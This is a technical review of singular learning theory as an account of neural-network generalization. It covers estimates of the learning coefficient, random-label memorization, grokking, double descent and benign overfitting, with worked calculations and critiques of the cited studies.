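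This was a favourable test. A network of the same architecture generated the data, so the truth was realizable. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which made the curved directions steep and easy for the walk to find, and the walks took 10,000 to 50,000 steps. No such check exists for a deep nonlinear network. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The two agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, so small batches did no harm there. But both samplers used the same γ, so the comparison would not have revealed an error caused by γ.

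### Image classifiers

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting of SGD at a time: the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) from 0 to 0.9. They ran each configuration with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. The paper plots these results as curves and does not report a correlation coefficient.

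Stronger L2 regularization (weight decay) was also associated with lower λ̂, but this result is harder to interpret because the networks were trained on the loss plus the weight penalty, while the walk used the loss alone. A minimum of the penalized loss is generally not a minimum of the loss itself, so the walk can find lower loss nearby, which reduces λ̂. This effect should grow with the penalty, which would produce the same trend even if the degeneracy did not change.

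On MNIST, the same paper compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that minimizes an approximation to the free energy around the current parameters. Each optimizer trained a 1.9-million-parameter network 80 times. As expected, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower λ̂, though λ̂ was around 1,000 for both. With 60,000 training images, λ/n would be about 0.017 nats, whereas the regular formula d/(2n) gives 15.5. An error of 0.017 nats is believable for MNIST, but the experiment did not compare it with the networks' test loss.

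The pattern can break down across architectures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured λ̂ in trained quadratic networks of different widths. λ̂ rose in proportion to width, although networks of every width eventually generalized. The paper infers that a wide network is not just the small network's solution plus redundant neurons. That inference is not secure, because the upper bounds on λ for ReLU and tanh networks also rise with every idle unit. Either way, ranking these networks by λ̂ would put the widest last without helping to predict which of them generalize.

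### Compression of language models

λ should also affect how coarsely one can store a network's weights. If a large volume of settings around w* has nearly the same loss, rounding the weights does little harm. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes this argument by matching the volume of a rounding cell to the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. To leading order, each of the d weights then needs

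(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models that all trained on the same text in the same order. They used saved versions of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, taken between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each version, they looked for the smallest number of evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5 nats. Within each model, this number rose linearly with λ̂ over a selected range of training steps (R² ≥ 0.98).

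The exceptions depend on the method of compression:

- Rounding with a cruder choice of range gave worse linear fits.
- Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations mostly followed λ̂, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship flattened late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend. Noise of the same size for every weight did not give a clear one, probably because the weights themselves change size during training.
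- When they removed attention heads at random, the loss curves were too rugged to yield a threshold.

The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in these models λ̂ and the number of values needed both rise during training. Plotting that number against the training step gives curves of similar shape, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit about as well. The paper does not compare λ̂ with such a quantity.

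The estimates are in the hundreds, and these sizes do not match the theory either. For λ = 500 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight in the largest model, whereas rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit. By the definition of λ̂, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 also means that the walk's average loss is 3.3 nats per token above the trained model's, but the volume law defines λ through settings with almost no excess loss. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic for large networks and compare λ̂ only within a single model, assuming that any bias from the temperature stays about the same through training. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives some support for reading the temperature as a choice of resolution. It proves that, under certain conditions, a walk cannot distinguish the data distribution from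 a truncated version of it.

Training lowers the loss of the Pythia language models, and the more accurate versions mostly have higher λ̂. This fits the Bayesian trade-off between loss and λ, but it means λ̂ can help compare the test error only of networks with about the same training loss.

### Equal training loss and simpler measures

For such networks, the theory predicts how much test loss should change with λ. The two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ/n, so if two networks are typical draws from the posterior, with the same training loss and the same best attainable loss L₀, the one with λ lower by Δ should have a test loss lower by 2Δ/n. For CIFAR-10, a difference of 1,000 in λ would mean a difference of 0.04 nats in test loss. The ResNet18 runs come closest to testing this, since most of them reached zero training loss, but Lau and colleagues did not fit a slope. Networks with zero training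 loss are also unlikely to be typical draws.

According to *G-TRACER* (2023), a 2019 study trained ResNet18 on photographs of house numbers and estimated the volume of the basin around each solution. The basins of solutions that generalized well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of solutions that generalized poorly. This difference, about 23,000 nats, could come from a gap of about 2,000 in λ at 70,000 examples, or from a difference in the constant c of the volume law.

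No study appears to test whether λ̂ predicts test error better than sharpness or weight size does across networks with equal training loss. The comparison matters because λ̂ is closely related to sharpness. *Flatness After All?* (2025) proposes the soft rank of the Hessian as the right measure of flatness. The soft rank is the sum of h/(h + c) over directions, where h is the curvature in each direction and c is the strength of weight decay. If the loss is quadratic around w*, a long walk gives a λ̂ of exactly half the soft rank, with γ/(nβ) in place of c. λ̂ can differ from this value only because of directions in which the loss is not quadratic, which are the directions singular learning theory was developed to handle.

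Evidence on rival measures is mixed. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired four measures of sharpness with four measures of complexity, such as the norm of the weights, and measured how often a network that scored lower on both had the larger gap between training and test loss. Well-chosen pairs did well in most settings. The size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness mattered more than the choice of curvature statistic, and perturbations of a finite size often did much better than curvature at a point. This is mildly encouraging for λ̂, which also measures the rise in loss over a finite distance, but they did not test λ̂.

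Such correlations can easily change sign. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, found that L2 regularization makes networks sharper by Hessian measures, although they generalize better. In the ResNet18 runs, L2 regularization lowered λ̂, which would favour λ̂ over sharpness if the sampling problem described above were ruled out on the same networks. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tested an approximation to Takeuchi's criterion, an older estimate of the gap between training and test loss in regular models. On a reduced version of MNIST, its rank correlation with the actual gap was −0.46, −0.63 and −0.19 for three small networks and 0.28 for a fourth. It worked well mainly for networks with many parameters per example, which behave almost like linear models. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and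 Generalization* (2023) suggests that such reversals occur because how well a measure predicts generalization depends on the dataset. In a simple linear model, the sum of the absolute weights is a good predictor if the true weights are sparse, while the largest absolute weight is a better one if they are dense.

Correlations across training settings are also confounded. Raising the learning rate changes λ̂, sharpness, weight size and test accuracy together, so the ResNet18 results would look the same if λ̂ had no influence on accuracy. Comparing runs that differ only in random seed would avoid this problem, but λ̂ hardly varied between seeds in the MNIST experiment, leaving little to correlate. Observational data are more useful for ruling claims out than for confirming them. If λ̂ predicted test error no better than the soft rank among networks with equal training loss, the singular part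 of the theory would have no demonstrated role in that error.

An experiment could instead lower λ̂ deliberately and keep everything else fixed. Entropy-SGD comes close to this, and comparing its test error with that of SGD at the same training loss would be informative. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a penalty applied during training can improve test performance without measuring what makes a network generalize. For example, Cheng and colleagues point out that penalizing the size of the weights often improves test performance, although one can rescale a ReLU network's weights without changing its predictions.

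### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem concerns a posterior and its loss on new data, whereas the measured learning coefficient λ̂ is estimated from the training loss near one point found by gradient descent. Connecting them takes two separate steps, one from the region near that point to the posterior and one from training loss to loss on new data.

The first is from the training loss to the loss on new data, and it is least secure when a model has more parameters than examples. Take ordinary linear regression with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples. The model is regular, so λ is 5,000. But the training loss is curved in at most 1,000 directions, so a long walk with a weak penalty gives λ̂ = 500. The low value comes from the shortage of data, not from degeneracy. The MNIST networks do not reach this limit, since their λ̂ of 1,000 is far below the number of training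 images. The penalty on distance adds another uncertainty. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the quantity they estimate equals the local learning coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

The second step is from the posterior to the solution that training selects. In September 2026, Levine called it "a central open question" whether the geometric account predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. He proposes starting with deep linear networks, where both the geometry and the training dynamics are explicit. Gradient descent there pauses near a series of saddle points, where the loss still has downhill directions. The usual definition of λ fails at a saddle because the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss at most ε higher does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, and asks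 whether the exponent governing how their volume shrinks rises each time the loss drops.

The choice of optimizer affects the estimates, but a theory that refers only to the posterior has no term for the optimizer. *Measuring Dead Directions* found that SGD and AdamW reached solutions with the same order of degeneracy in the direction it examined, yet λ̂ for the surrounding block differed thirtyfold.

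The closest thing to a link is *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which shows that, at small learning rates, the noise in SGLD pulls the parameters along the valleys of lowest loss towards more singular regions, and that the pull grows without limit near them. For example, the loss a²b² has two valleys, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. In the valley b = 0, at a distance a from the crossing, noise can move b over a range proportional to 1/a. The valley is therefore wider near the crossing, and the parameters drift towards it with a force proportional to 1/a.

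The theorem requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction. The noise in SGD comes from differences between the examples' gradients. Once a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each of these gradients is zero, so the noise vanishes and this pull towards singular solutions stops.

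## Experiments with random labels and memorization

A network can also fit its training examples exactly when the labels carry no information about them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed this by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing each of the 50,000 training labels with one of the ten classes chosen at random. They kept the architectures, the optimizer and its settings the same. These are their results with weight decay and data augmentation switched off, in per cent:

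| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of about 1.28 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of randomized labels.

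Their proof that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n weights, plus one for each input coordinate, can fit any labels on n points takes three steps:

1. Project the points onto a line so that all n land at different positions. This takes one weight per input coordinate.
2. Give each hidden unit a threshold just below one point, so that the unit is active on that point and every point to its right. This takes n thresholds.
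3. Set the n output weights from left to right. Each new weight corrects the output at its own point and leaves the points to the left unchanged.

For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 coordinates, such a network needs 102,352 weights.

The experiment rules out explanations based only on the architecture, its size or the optimizer, since none of these changed while the Inception network's test error rose from 14 to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues name VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability among the explanations it rules out. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Uniform stability limits how much one training example can affect the learned function, and it is a property of the algorithm whatever the labels are.

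Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that random labels would have produced a high training error if SGD reached only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. They also criticize later explanations that appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Classical theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of functions to generalization, but they know of none for a single function. They add that the classical guarantees are worst-case, so a complex class could still do well on the distributions that suit it. Watanabe's λ/n law, by contrast, is a theorem about particular distributions.

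### The learning coefficient for random labels

Since λ depends on the true distribution, changing the labels changes λ. With random labels, each of the ten classes has probability one tenth for every image, and a network can represent this distribution by making its ten outputs equal.

The learning coefficient λ can be calculated exactly for the network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Its inputs are bounded, so a sufficiently negative bias switches a hidden unit off for every image, and small changes to that unit's weights then have no effect. With all the units off, the only remaining condition is that the ten output biases are equal. This imposes nine constraints, so λ = 4.5, provided the prior allows biases that negative. No other true parameter has a lower coefficient, because making the output biases unequal always raises the loss to second order. By comparison, d/2 is 604,933.

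As the number of examples grows, the Bayes learner's predictions therefore approach equal probability for all ten classes, which is the best possible prediction for random labels. Under the λ/n law, its error is 0.00009 nats for 50,000 examples. A random draw from the posterior would have a training loss close to the entropy of the labels, log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, whereas the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had losses near zero.

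The theorem does not describe networks that memorize random labels. Even its local form, as Levine states it, requires parameters that minimize the population loss, which is the expected loss on new data. A network that puts 99 per cent of its probability on one class has an average loss of about 6.1 nats on new images with random labels, compared with 2.3 for guessing uniformly. Its parameters are therefore not a minimum of the population loss, and λ is undefined at them.

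### The price of memorizing

One can still use the free-energy formula as a heuristic. Guessing 50,000 labels uniformly among ten classes gives a total log loss of 115,129 nats, and memorizing them removes nearly all of it. Since log n is about 10.8, memorizing has the lower free energy if its effective coefficient exceeds that of guessing by less than about 10,640, which is under 2 per cent of d/2. We can't tell from the parameter count whether a memorizing solution could have a coefficient that low.

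The penalty for memorizing random labels can be bounded without taking a limit. For a fixed set of images, Z_n is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to a labelling. These probabilities add up to 1 over all 10^50,000 labellings, so their average is 10^(−50,000), and at most one labelling in a hundred can have more than 100 times the average. The parameter settings that fit a given labelling with a total loss below 1 nat have a combined prior probability of at most about three times Z_n. For at least 99 per cent of labellings, the penalty for memorizing is therefore at least 115,123 nats, so the effective coefficient is at least 10,640, and memorizing can at best roughly break even with uniform guessing.

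The network with 512 hidden units can guess if each unit's ten outgoing weights are nearly equal, but this constrains 4,617 directions and adds a penalty of about 25,000 nats to leading order. The Bayes learner would therefore memorize only if the penalty for memorizing were between roughly 115,000 and 140,000 nats, which requires the prior to give a typical random labelling not too much less than an equal share of the probability. Sampling experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that it does not, since their random networks produced simple labellings far more often than complicated ones. The Bayes learner would thus probably guess at 50,000 examples as well.

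The exact argument applies to every Bayesian model, regular or singular, so the random-label experiment gives no reason to prefer λ to the plain volume of parameter space. The bound on test error that Valle Pérez and colleagues derived from that volume is also correctly uninformative on random labels. With two classes, −log P(S) is at least about n log 2 for almost every random labelling, so the bound is no better than 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

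In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. By the end, the networks' predictions matched on the training images. On unseen images, each network became more confident as training continued, while their predictions differed more. Across starting weights, the predicted label of a given test image was uniformly distributed. Averaging the predictions of many such networks would therefore come close to guessing, although each network makes confident errors. This is an extreme case of the gap between the Bayes and Gibbs errors.

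Attri and Guth also found that the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on n examples fitted a + b/n, with a = 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for true ones. Each random label therefore needed fewer presentations when there were more of them. By the argument above, each extra random label reduces the log volume of solutions by at least 2.3 nats on average, however many came before. The volume of a solution and the time SGD takes to reach it can evidently change quite differently as random labels are added.

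### Measured coefficients of memorizing networks

No study appears to have estimated λ̂ for the same image classifier under true and shuffled labels. The closest comparison uses addition modulo a prime p, in which a network receives two numbers and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) compared networks trained on this task with networks of the same design trained on a random table of answers. The table was symmetric, so swapping the two inputs left the answer unchanged, but it had no other pattern to learn.

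For addition, λ̂ grew linearly with p and was within a factor of two of the value predicted for an idealized network. For the random tables, it grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of memorized entries almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. Larger tables were hard to fit because the number of entries grows as p² and the number of parameters only as p. Where the two sets of experiments overlapped, the memorizing networks had the higher λ̂.

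This supports the idea that λ̂ can detect memorization using only training data. But a random table differs from the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. The table is a fixed function on finitely many inputs, so a network that has learned all of it minimizes the population loss. A network that memorizes randomly labeled training data still cannot predict the random labels of new examples.

### Grokking

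Modular addition is also the standard setting for grokking, the long delay between memorizing and generalizing. Advocates of singular learning theory interpret grokking as a move from a solution with high λ to one with low λ. Strictly speaking, though, the theory predicts such a move as the number of examples n grows, whereas grokking happens during training at fixed n.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether free energy predicts the length of the delay. Its hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, is that

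time to grok ∝ exp(β · ΔF),

where ΔF is the free-energy difference between the memorizing and generalizing stages and β is a constant set by the training procedure. The experiment trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the addition table for p = 53, of which 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the delay had a negative slope against ΔF, with a low R². The paper counts this as support, but for positive β the formula as written implies a positive slope.

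The test has other weaknesses. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok removes the longest delays from the sample. Reaction rates also depend on the height of the barrier between two states, a factor the paper leaves to future work. A second test used 60 tiny networks that learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The slope was upward, but its sign changed with the method of detecting transitions, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

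A lower λ̂ does not always mean better generalization. In a sine-wave fitting task described in a footnote, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ̂ than a small linear model built from sine waves, which generalized. The wide network is so degenerate that even its memorizing solution has a low λ̂. At best, then, λ̂ separates memorizing from generalizing solutions within one architecture.

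*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, from March 2026, derives formulas for λ in networks that square their activations. It argues that grokking moves the network from a region with higher λ to one with lower λ. With p = 53 and H = 1,024 hidden units, however, the formulas give:

| Solution | λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, hidden weights frozen | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pH | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
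| Generalizing, all weights free | ½H(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The generalizing value is about three times the upper limit for memorizing, but for the argument to hold, it should be lower. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorizing formula counts only output weights. The generalizing formula also assumes a typical function for a network of that size, and modular addition may well be more degenerate than a typical function, as the paper acknowledges. The formula removes only one rescaling symmetry per hidden unit and gives 99 per cent of d/2.

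Such a large λ could not describe the learner at this sample size anyway. The training set has about 1,124 pairs, and under a log loss guessing would cost about 4,460 nats. A solution whose penalty is λ log n can beat that only if λ is below about 635. (The paper trained with squared error, so this is a rough comparison.)

The measured curves fit the argument better than the formulas do. Averaged over 100 runs, both λ̂ and the sum of the loss's curvatures rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed constant and validation accuracy climbed. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalized, when λ̂ kept falling and the curvature began to rise. During the transition, λ̂ therefore provided little information beyond what the curvature provided. Changing the sampler's settings changed the final estimate of λ̂ by orders of magnitude, so only the shape of its curve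 is informative.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also reported that λ̂ follows the loss on held-out data during training. A commenter on their post could not see where generalization began in the curve and suggested that the falling training loss explained the rise in λ̂. The two studies also got different results for width. λ̂ rose more slowly than network size in the 2023 experiments, but in proportion to width in the squared networks.

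Whether a network memorizes or generalizes can also depend on the optimizer. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained networks on 3,225 of the 16,129 sums modulo 127. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the generalizing solution, and a rate of 0.005 led to a memorizing one. Tian argues that both optima exist at this data size and that small steps keep the network in the basin of the generalizing one. Because the data and architecture are the same at all three rates, the posterior is too, so λ alone cannot explain the difference. In the ResNet18 experiments, by contrast, higher learning rates went with better test accuracy.

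Even the form of the preferred solutions, those with the lowest λ, is uncertain. Trained networks solve modular addition with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. For squared networks, Levine lists as an open problem whether every exact solution with the lowest λ must consist of units that each use a single frequency. The smallest unresolved case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

### Prediction or restatement

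For natural data, singular learning theory mostly restates that generalization depends on the data, because nobody can calculate λ for photographs before training. Inferring a small λ from the network's good generalization would be circular. The theory does make predictions when the true distribution is specified. It gives λ for a small teacher network or for uniform guessing, and its prediction for random labels is correct for the Bayesian learner but fails for SGD.

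In the random-label experiment, the theory's result also depends heavily on how the true distribution is specified. The same 50,000 labels could be fresh noise or entries in a fixed table that assigns one arbitrary class to each image. If they are noise, λ is 4.5. If they come from a table, representing the true distribution on those images takes at least about 115,000 nats for almost every table, however the theory divides that amount between λ log n and the constant term. Each image appears only once in the training set, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

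Estimating λ from the training data alone could turn the restatement into a prediction. This would mean training the same classifier on true and on shuffled labels, computing λ̂ with identical sampler settings, and only then looking at the test error. If the leading term accounted for all the information needed to memorize the labels, λ̂ for the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels would be at least 10,640, about ten times the values measured on MNIST.

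## Double descent and benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. For example, a network can memorize some wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones. In double descent, test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just barely fit every training example, and then falls again. Aoyagi has written that learning coefficients explain double descent. Linear regression is a good setting for examining this claim because theorists can calculate every quantity involved.

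### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fit polynomials of increasing degree to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). The degree-1 polynomial is too simple to follow the curve, and the degree-5 polynomial follows it well. The degree-20 polynomial passes through every point but swings wildly between them. The degree-50 polynomial also passes through every point, yet it predicts better than the degree-20 polynomial.

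Past the threshold, infinitely many polynomials fit all 20 points, so the method needs a rule to choose one. Polson and Sokolov use the minimum-norm solution, whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* used such examples to correct Skalse's contrast between polynomials and networks, since adding higher-degree terms past the threshold often keeps improving a polynomial's predictions.

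For a case with exact numbers, suppose a linear model has p independent standard normal features and n = 100 training examples, with noise of variance 1. Draw each true coefficient from a normal distribution with variance 4/p, so that the signal has four times the variance of the noise. The average squared error of the minimum-norm fit, measured against the true function, is

p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and

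4(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1.

The term 4(1 − n/p) is the error from signal that the learner misses, because 100 examples span only 100 of the p directions. The other terms come from fitting noise. The table also lists the error of a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the truth (from a large-size approximation) and the value given by the λ/n law, which for squared error is 2λ/n = p/n.

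| Features p | Minimum-norm fit | Bayes, matched prior | λ/n law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 110 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 10.0 |

There is no first descent in this table because the model can represent the true function at every size. In the second descent, the error falls to about 3, then rises slowly towards 4, the error of always predicting zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which treats the same kind of model, warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

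The peak in test error comes from variance. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) explains that near the interpolation threshold the smallest singular values of the data matrix approach zero. Least squares divides label noise by these values, so a little noise produces very large coefficients. With many more features than examples, the smallest singular values move away from zero again and the variance falls. The paper also describes models with several peaks, for instance when the inputs vary on several well-separated scales.

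This account is rigorous for linear regression, random features and kernel methods. For deep networks, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) still calls a complete theory elusive. Researchers also dispute how much the peak matters in practice. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) finds little evidence that phenomena such as double descent appear in real applications.

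### Aoyagi's claim

The claim is one sentence in the introduction to Aoyagi's 2025 paper, where she credits it to her 2024 work on deep linear networks. She describes double descent as generalization error and training error decreasing together. That fits the behavior past the interpolation threshold but leaves out the peak in generalization error.

Learning coefficients help explain the overparameterized side of the double descent curve. In linear networks, the learning coefficient λ levels off as layers get wider and falls as networks get deeper, so a Bayesian learner's error need not grow with the network. But λ never rises to a peak and then falls, as test error does in double descent. Nor does λ alone explain why training and test error fall together, because training error also depends on the singular fluctuation ν, for which Aoyagi gives no formula.

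The λ/n law also fails to describe the peak, because it holds for a fixed model as n grows and the peak occurs where n is close to p. If p is instead fixed at 100 in the linear example and n increases, the minimum-norm error is 3.0 at 50 examples, 11.1 at 110, 1.0 at 200 and 0.11 at 1,000. The law gives 2.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.10, so it becomes accurate only well past the peak. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives the next term in the expansion as −(m − 1)/(n log n), which does not reduce the gap because m = 1 in this model and the term is zero.

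The linear model is also regular, so λ is p/2 on both sides of the threshold. Double descent can therefore occur without singularities. The commenter who raised polynomial regression guessed that networks show the effect more strongly because their solutions range from very small to very large λ. That may be true, but it would supplement the variance account.

Skalse rejects the theory as an explanation of generalization, but he wrote in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that he would not be very surprised if it gave a good account of double descent or grokking, because he thought it well suited to studying phase shifts. In Watanabe's theory, a phase transition happens when the posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another. This does not happen in linear regression, where the posterior under a normal prior is a single normal distribution at every size. If the theory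 adds anything here, it will probably be for networks that learn their features.

The measured coefficient λ̂ might follow the peak in test error even though λ does not. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) tracks effective dimensionality, a count of well-determined directions in parameter space, for a ResNet-18 and a linear model. In both, this count rises up to the interpolation regime and then falls along with the test error. Effective dimensionality usually has the same formula as the soft rank, and λ̂ is half the soft rank where the loss is quadratic. Nobody appears to have measured λ̂ across an interpolation threshold. If λ̂ did peak there, the curvature of the training loss would be enough to explain why.

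### Bayesian learners and the peak

In the table, the Bayesian learner's error does not peak at the threshold. Its posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. For this prior, the penalty is p/4 times that sum, or 25 times at p = 100. In a direction where the squared singular value of the data matrix is 0.01, least squares multiplies the noise variance by 100, while the posterior mean multiplies it by 0.01/(25.01)², or about 0.00002.

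More generally, if the truth is a draw from the prior, no estimator has a lower average squared error than the posterior mean. Always predicting zero has an error of 4, so the Bayesian error cannot exceed 4 at any size. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2021), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved a related result, that tuning the ridge penalty removes the peak in linear regression with features of this kind. However, *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* cites work in which the best penalty is zero or negative.

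The peak in error returns when the prior is badly matched. If the prior variance is 100 times too large, the Bayesian error at p = 100 rises from about 1.6 to about 9.6. λ is 50 under both priors, so it can't be used to predict which one produces the peak.

Polson and Sokolov also put the prior at the centre of their account. They define R(M) as the squared error of the posterior mean in a model of size M, averaged over the prior and the data. Bayesian double descent occurs when R(M) falls again once M exceeds the number of examples, n. They argue that this is compatible with the Bayesian preference for simpler models, and that BIC misses it because its approximation is poor when parameters outnumber examples. However, their polynomial example uses the minimum-norm fit, which is the limit of a posterior mean as the assumed noise goes to zero. The example therefore shows a peak when the data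 are wrongly assumed to be noise-free. They suggest that double descent "may be partly a mirage" produced by the choice of prior.

Double descent can also depend on temperature. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) solves a generative model and finds double descent only in a window of inverse temperatures. The window starts at a threshold that depends on the model that produced the data, so a posterior at a high enough temperature has no peak.

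### Fitting noise at little cost

Linear regression can also overfit benignly. For example, suppose the data has 10 strong features with variance 1 and a million weak ones with variance 0.0001 each. The true function is the sum of the strong features, and the noise again has variance 1. With 10,000 examples, the minimum-norm solution fits every noisy label exactly, but its squared error against the true function is only about 0.012.

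Together, the weak features give each training example its own direction, which has squared length about 100 and is nearly perpendicular to the other examples' directions. The solution fits each example's noise along that example's direction. A new example overlaps with each direction by only about a thousandth, and 10,000 errors of that size with random signs add up to a variance of 0.01. Estimating the ten strong coefficients adds 0.001 to the error, and shrinking them by 1 per cent adds another 0.001.

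Peter Bartlett and colleagues found the general conditions in 2020. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the input along its principal directions. For each k, define two effective ranks of the directions after the first k:

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}, and

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …).

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, fitting noise of variance σ² then costs

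σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all go to zero. The last condition ensures that the learner recovers the signal. In the example, k* is 10, R_{k*} is a million and r₀ is 110, so k*/n is 0.001, n/R_{k*} is 0.01 and r₀/n is 0.011. The earlier model with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples fails the last condition. Noise adds little error because n/R₀ is 0.1, but r₀/n is 10 and the learner misses 90 per cent of the signal.

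The model that overfits benignly is regular, with λ = 500,005, so singularities cannot be the reason it predicts well. At 10,000 examples, the λ/n law would give an error of 50 nats, but the minimum-norm solution's error is about 0.006.

Deep networks show something similar. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) randomly changed 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained three fully connected networks. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 passes through the data. It then fitted the wrong labels while its test loss rose. After about 7,000 passes, the loss began to fall again. As with grokking, these changes happen at fixed n, so the posterior formulas cannot describe them.

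In that network, mislabelled images came to produce different activations in the later layers from correctly labelled images of the same class. This resembles the linear case, where the noise has its own directions. But this separation cannot be the whole explanation for the second fall in test loss, because a network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well and fitted the labels equally closely, and its test loss never fell a second time.

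A model can also predict well without fitting its training data exactly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a noise-free linear model with one informative direction and 50,000 nuisance directions. The minimum-norm interpolator needs 500 examples to reduce its test error to about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The best combination of training examples reaches the same level with about 15, but only by overshooting the training labels.

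### Interpolators and the posterior

Sterkenburg and colleagues give a simple argument that interpolators, classifiers with no training errors, fall outside classical theory. If label noise gives even the best classifier an error rate of q, an interpolator's test error exceeds its training error by at least q, however much data it is trained on. In Watanabe's formulas the gap is 2ν/n, which shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows, because a posterior draw at inverse temperature 1 does not fit the noise when n is large.

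In Watanabe's formulas, the Gibbs training and generalization errors, averaged over datasets, add up to 2λ/(βn) at inverse temperature β. With noise of variance 1, a model that fits every training label exactly has an average training error of −½. If the formulas applied to such a model, its generalization error would be at least ½, which means a squared error of at least 2 on new labels, twice the noise variance. Ranade and Sahai call behaviour like this tempered overfitting, and their example is a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. But the minimum-norm solution with a million weak features has a squared error of 1.012 on new labels. Lowering the temperature would not close this gap, because as β grows the sum of the two errors only falls to zero, which leaves the generalization error at ½.

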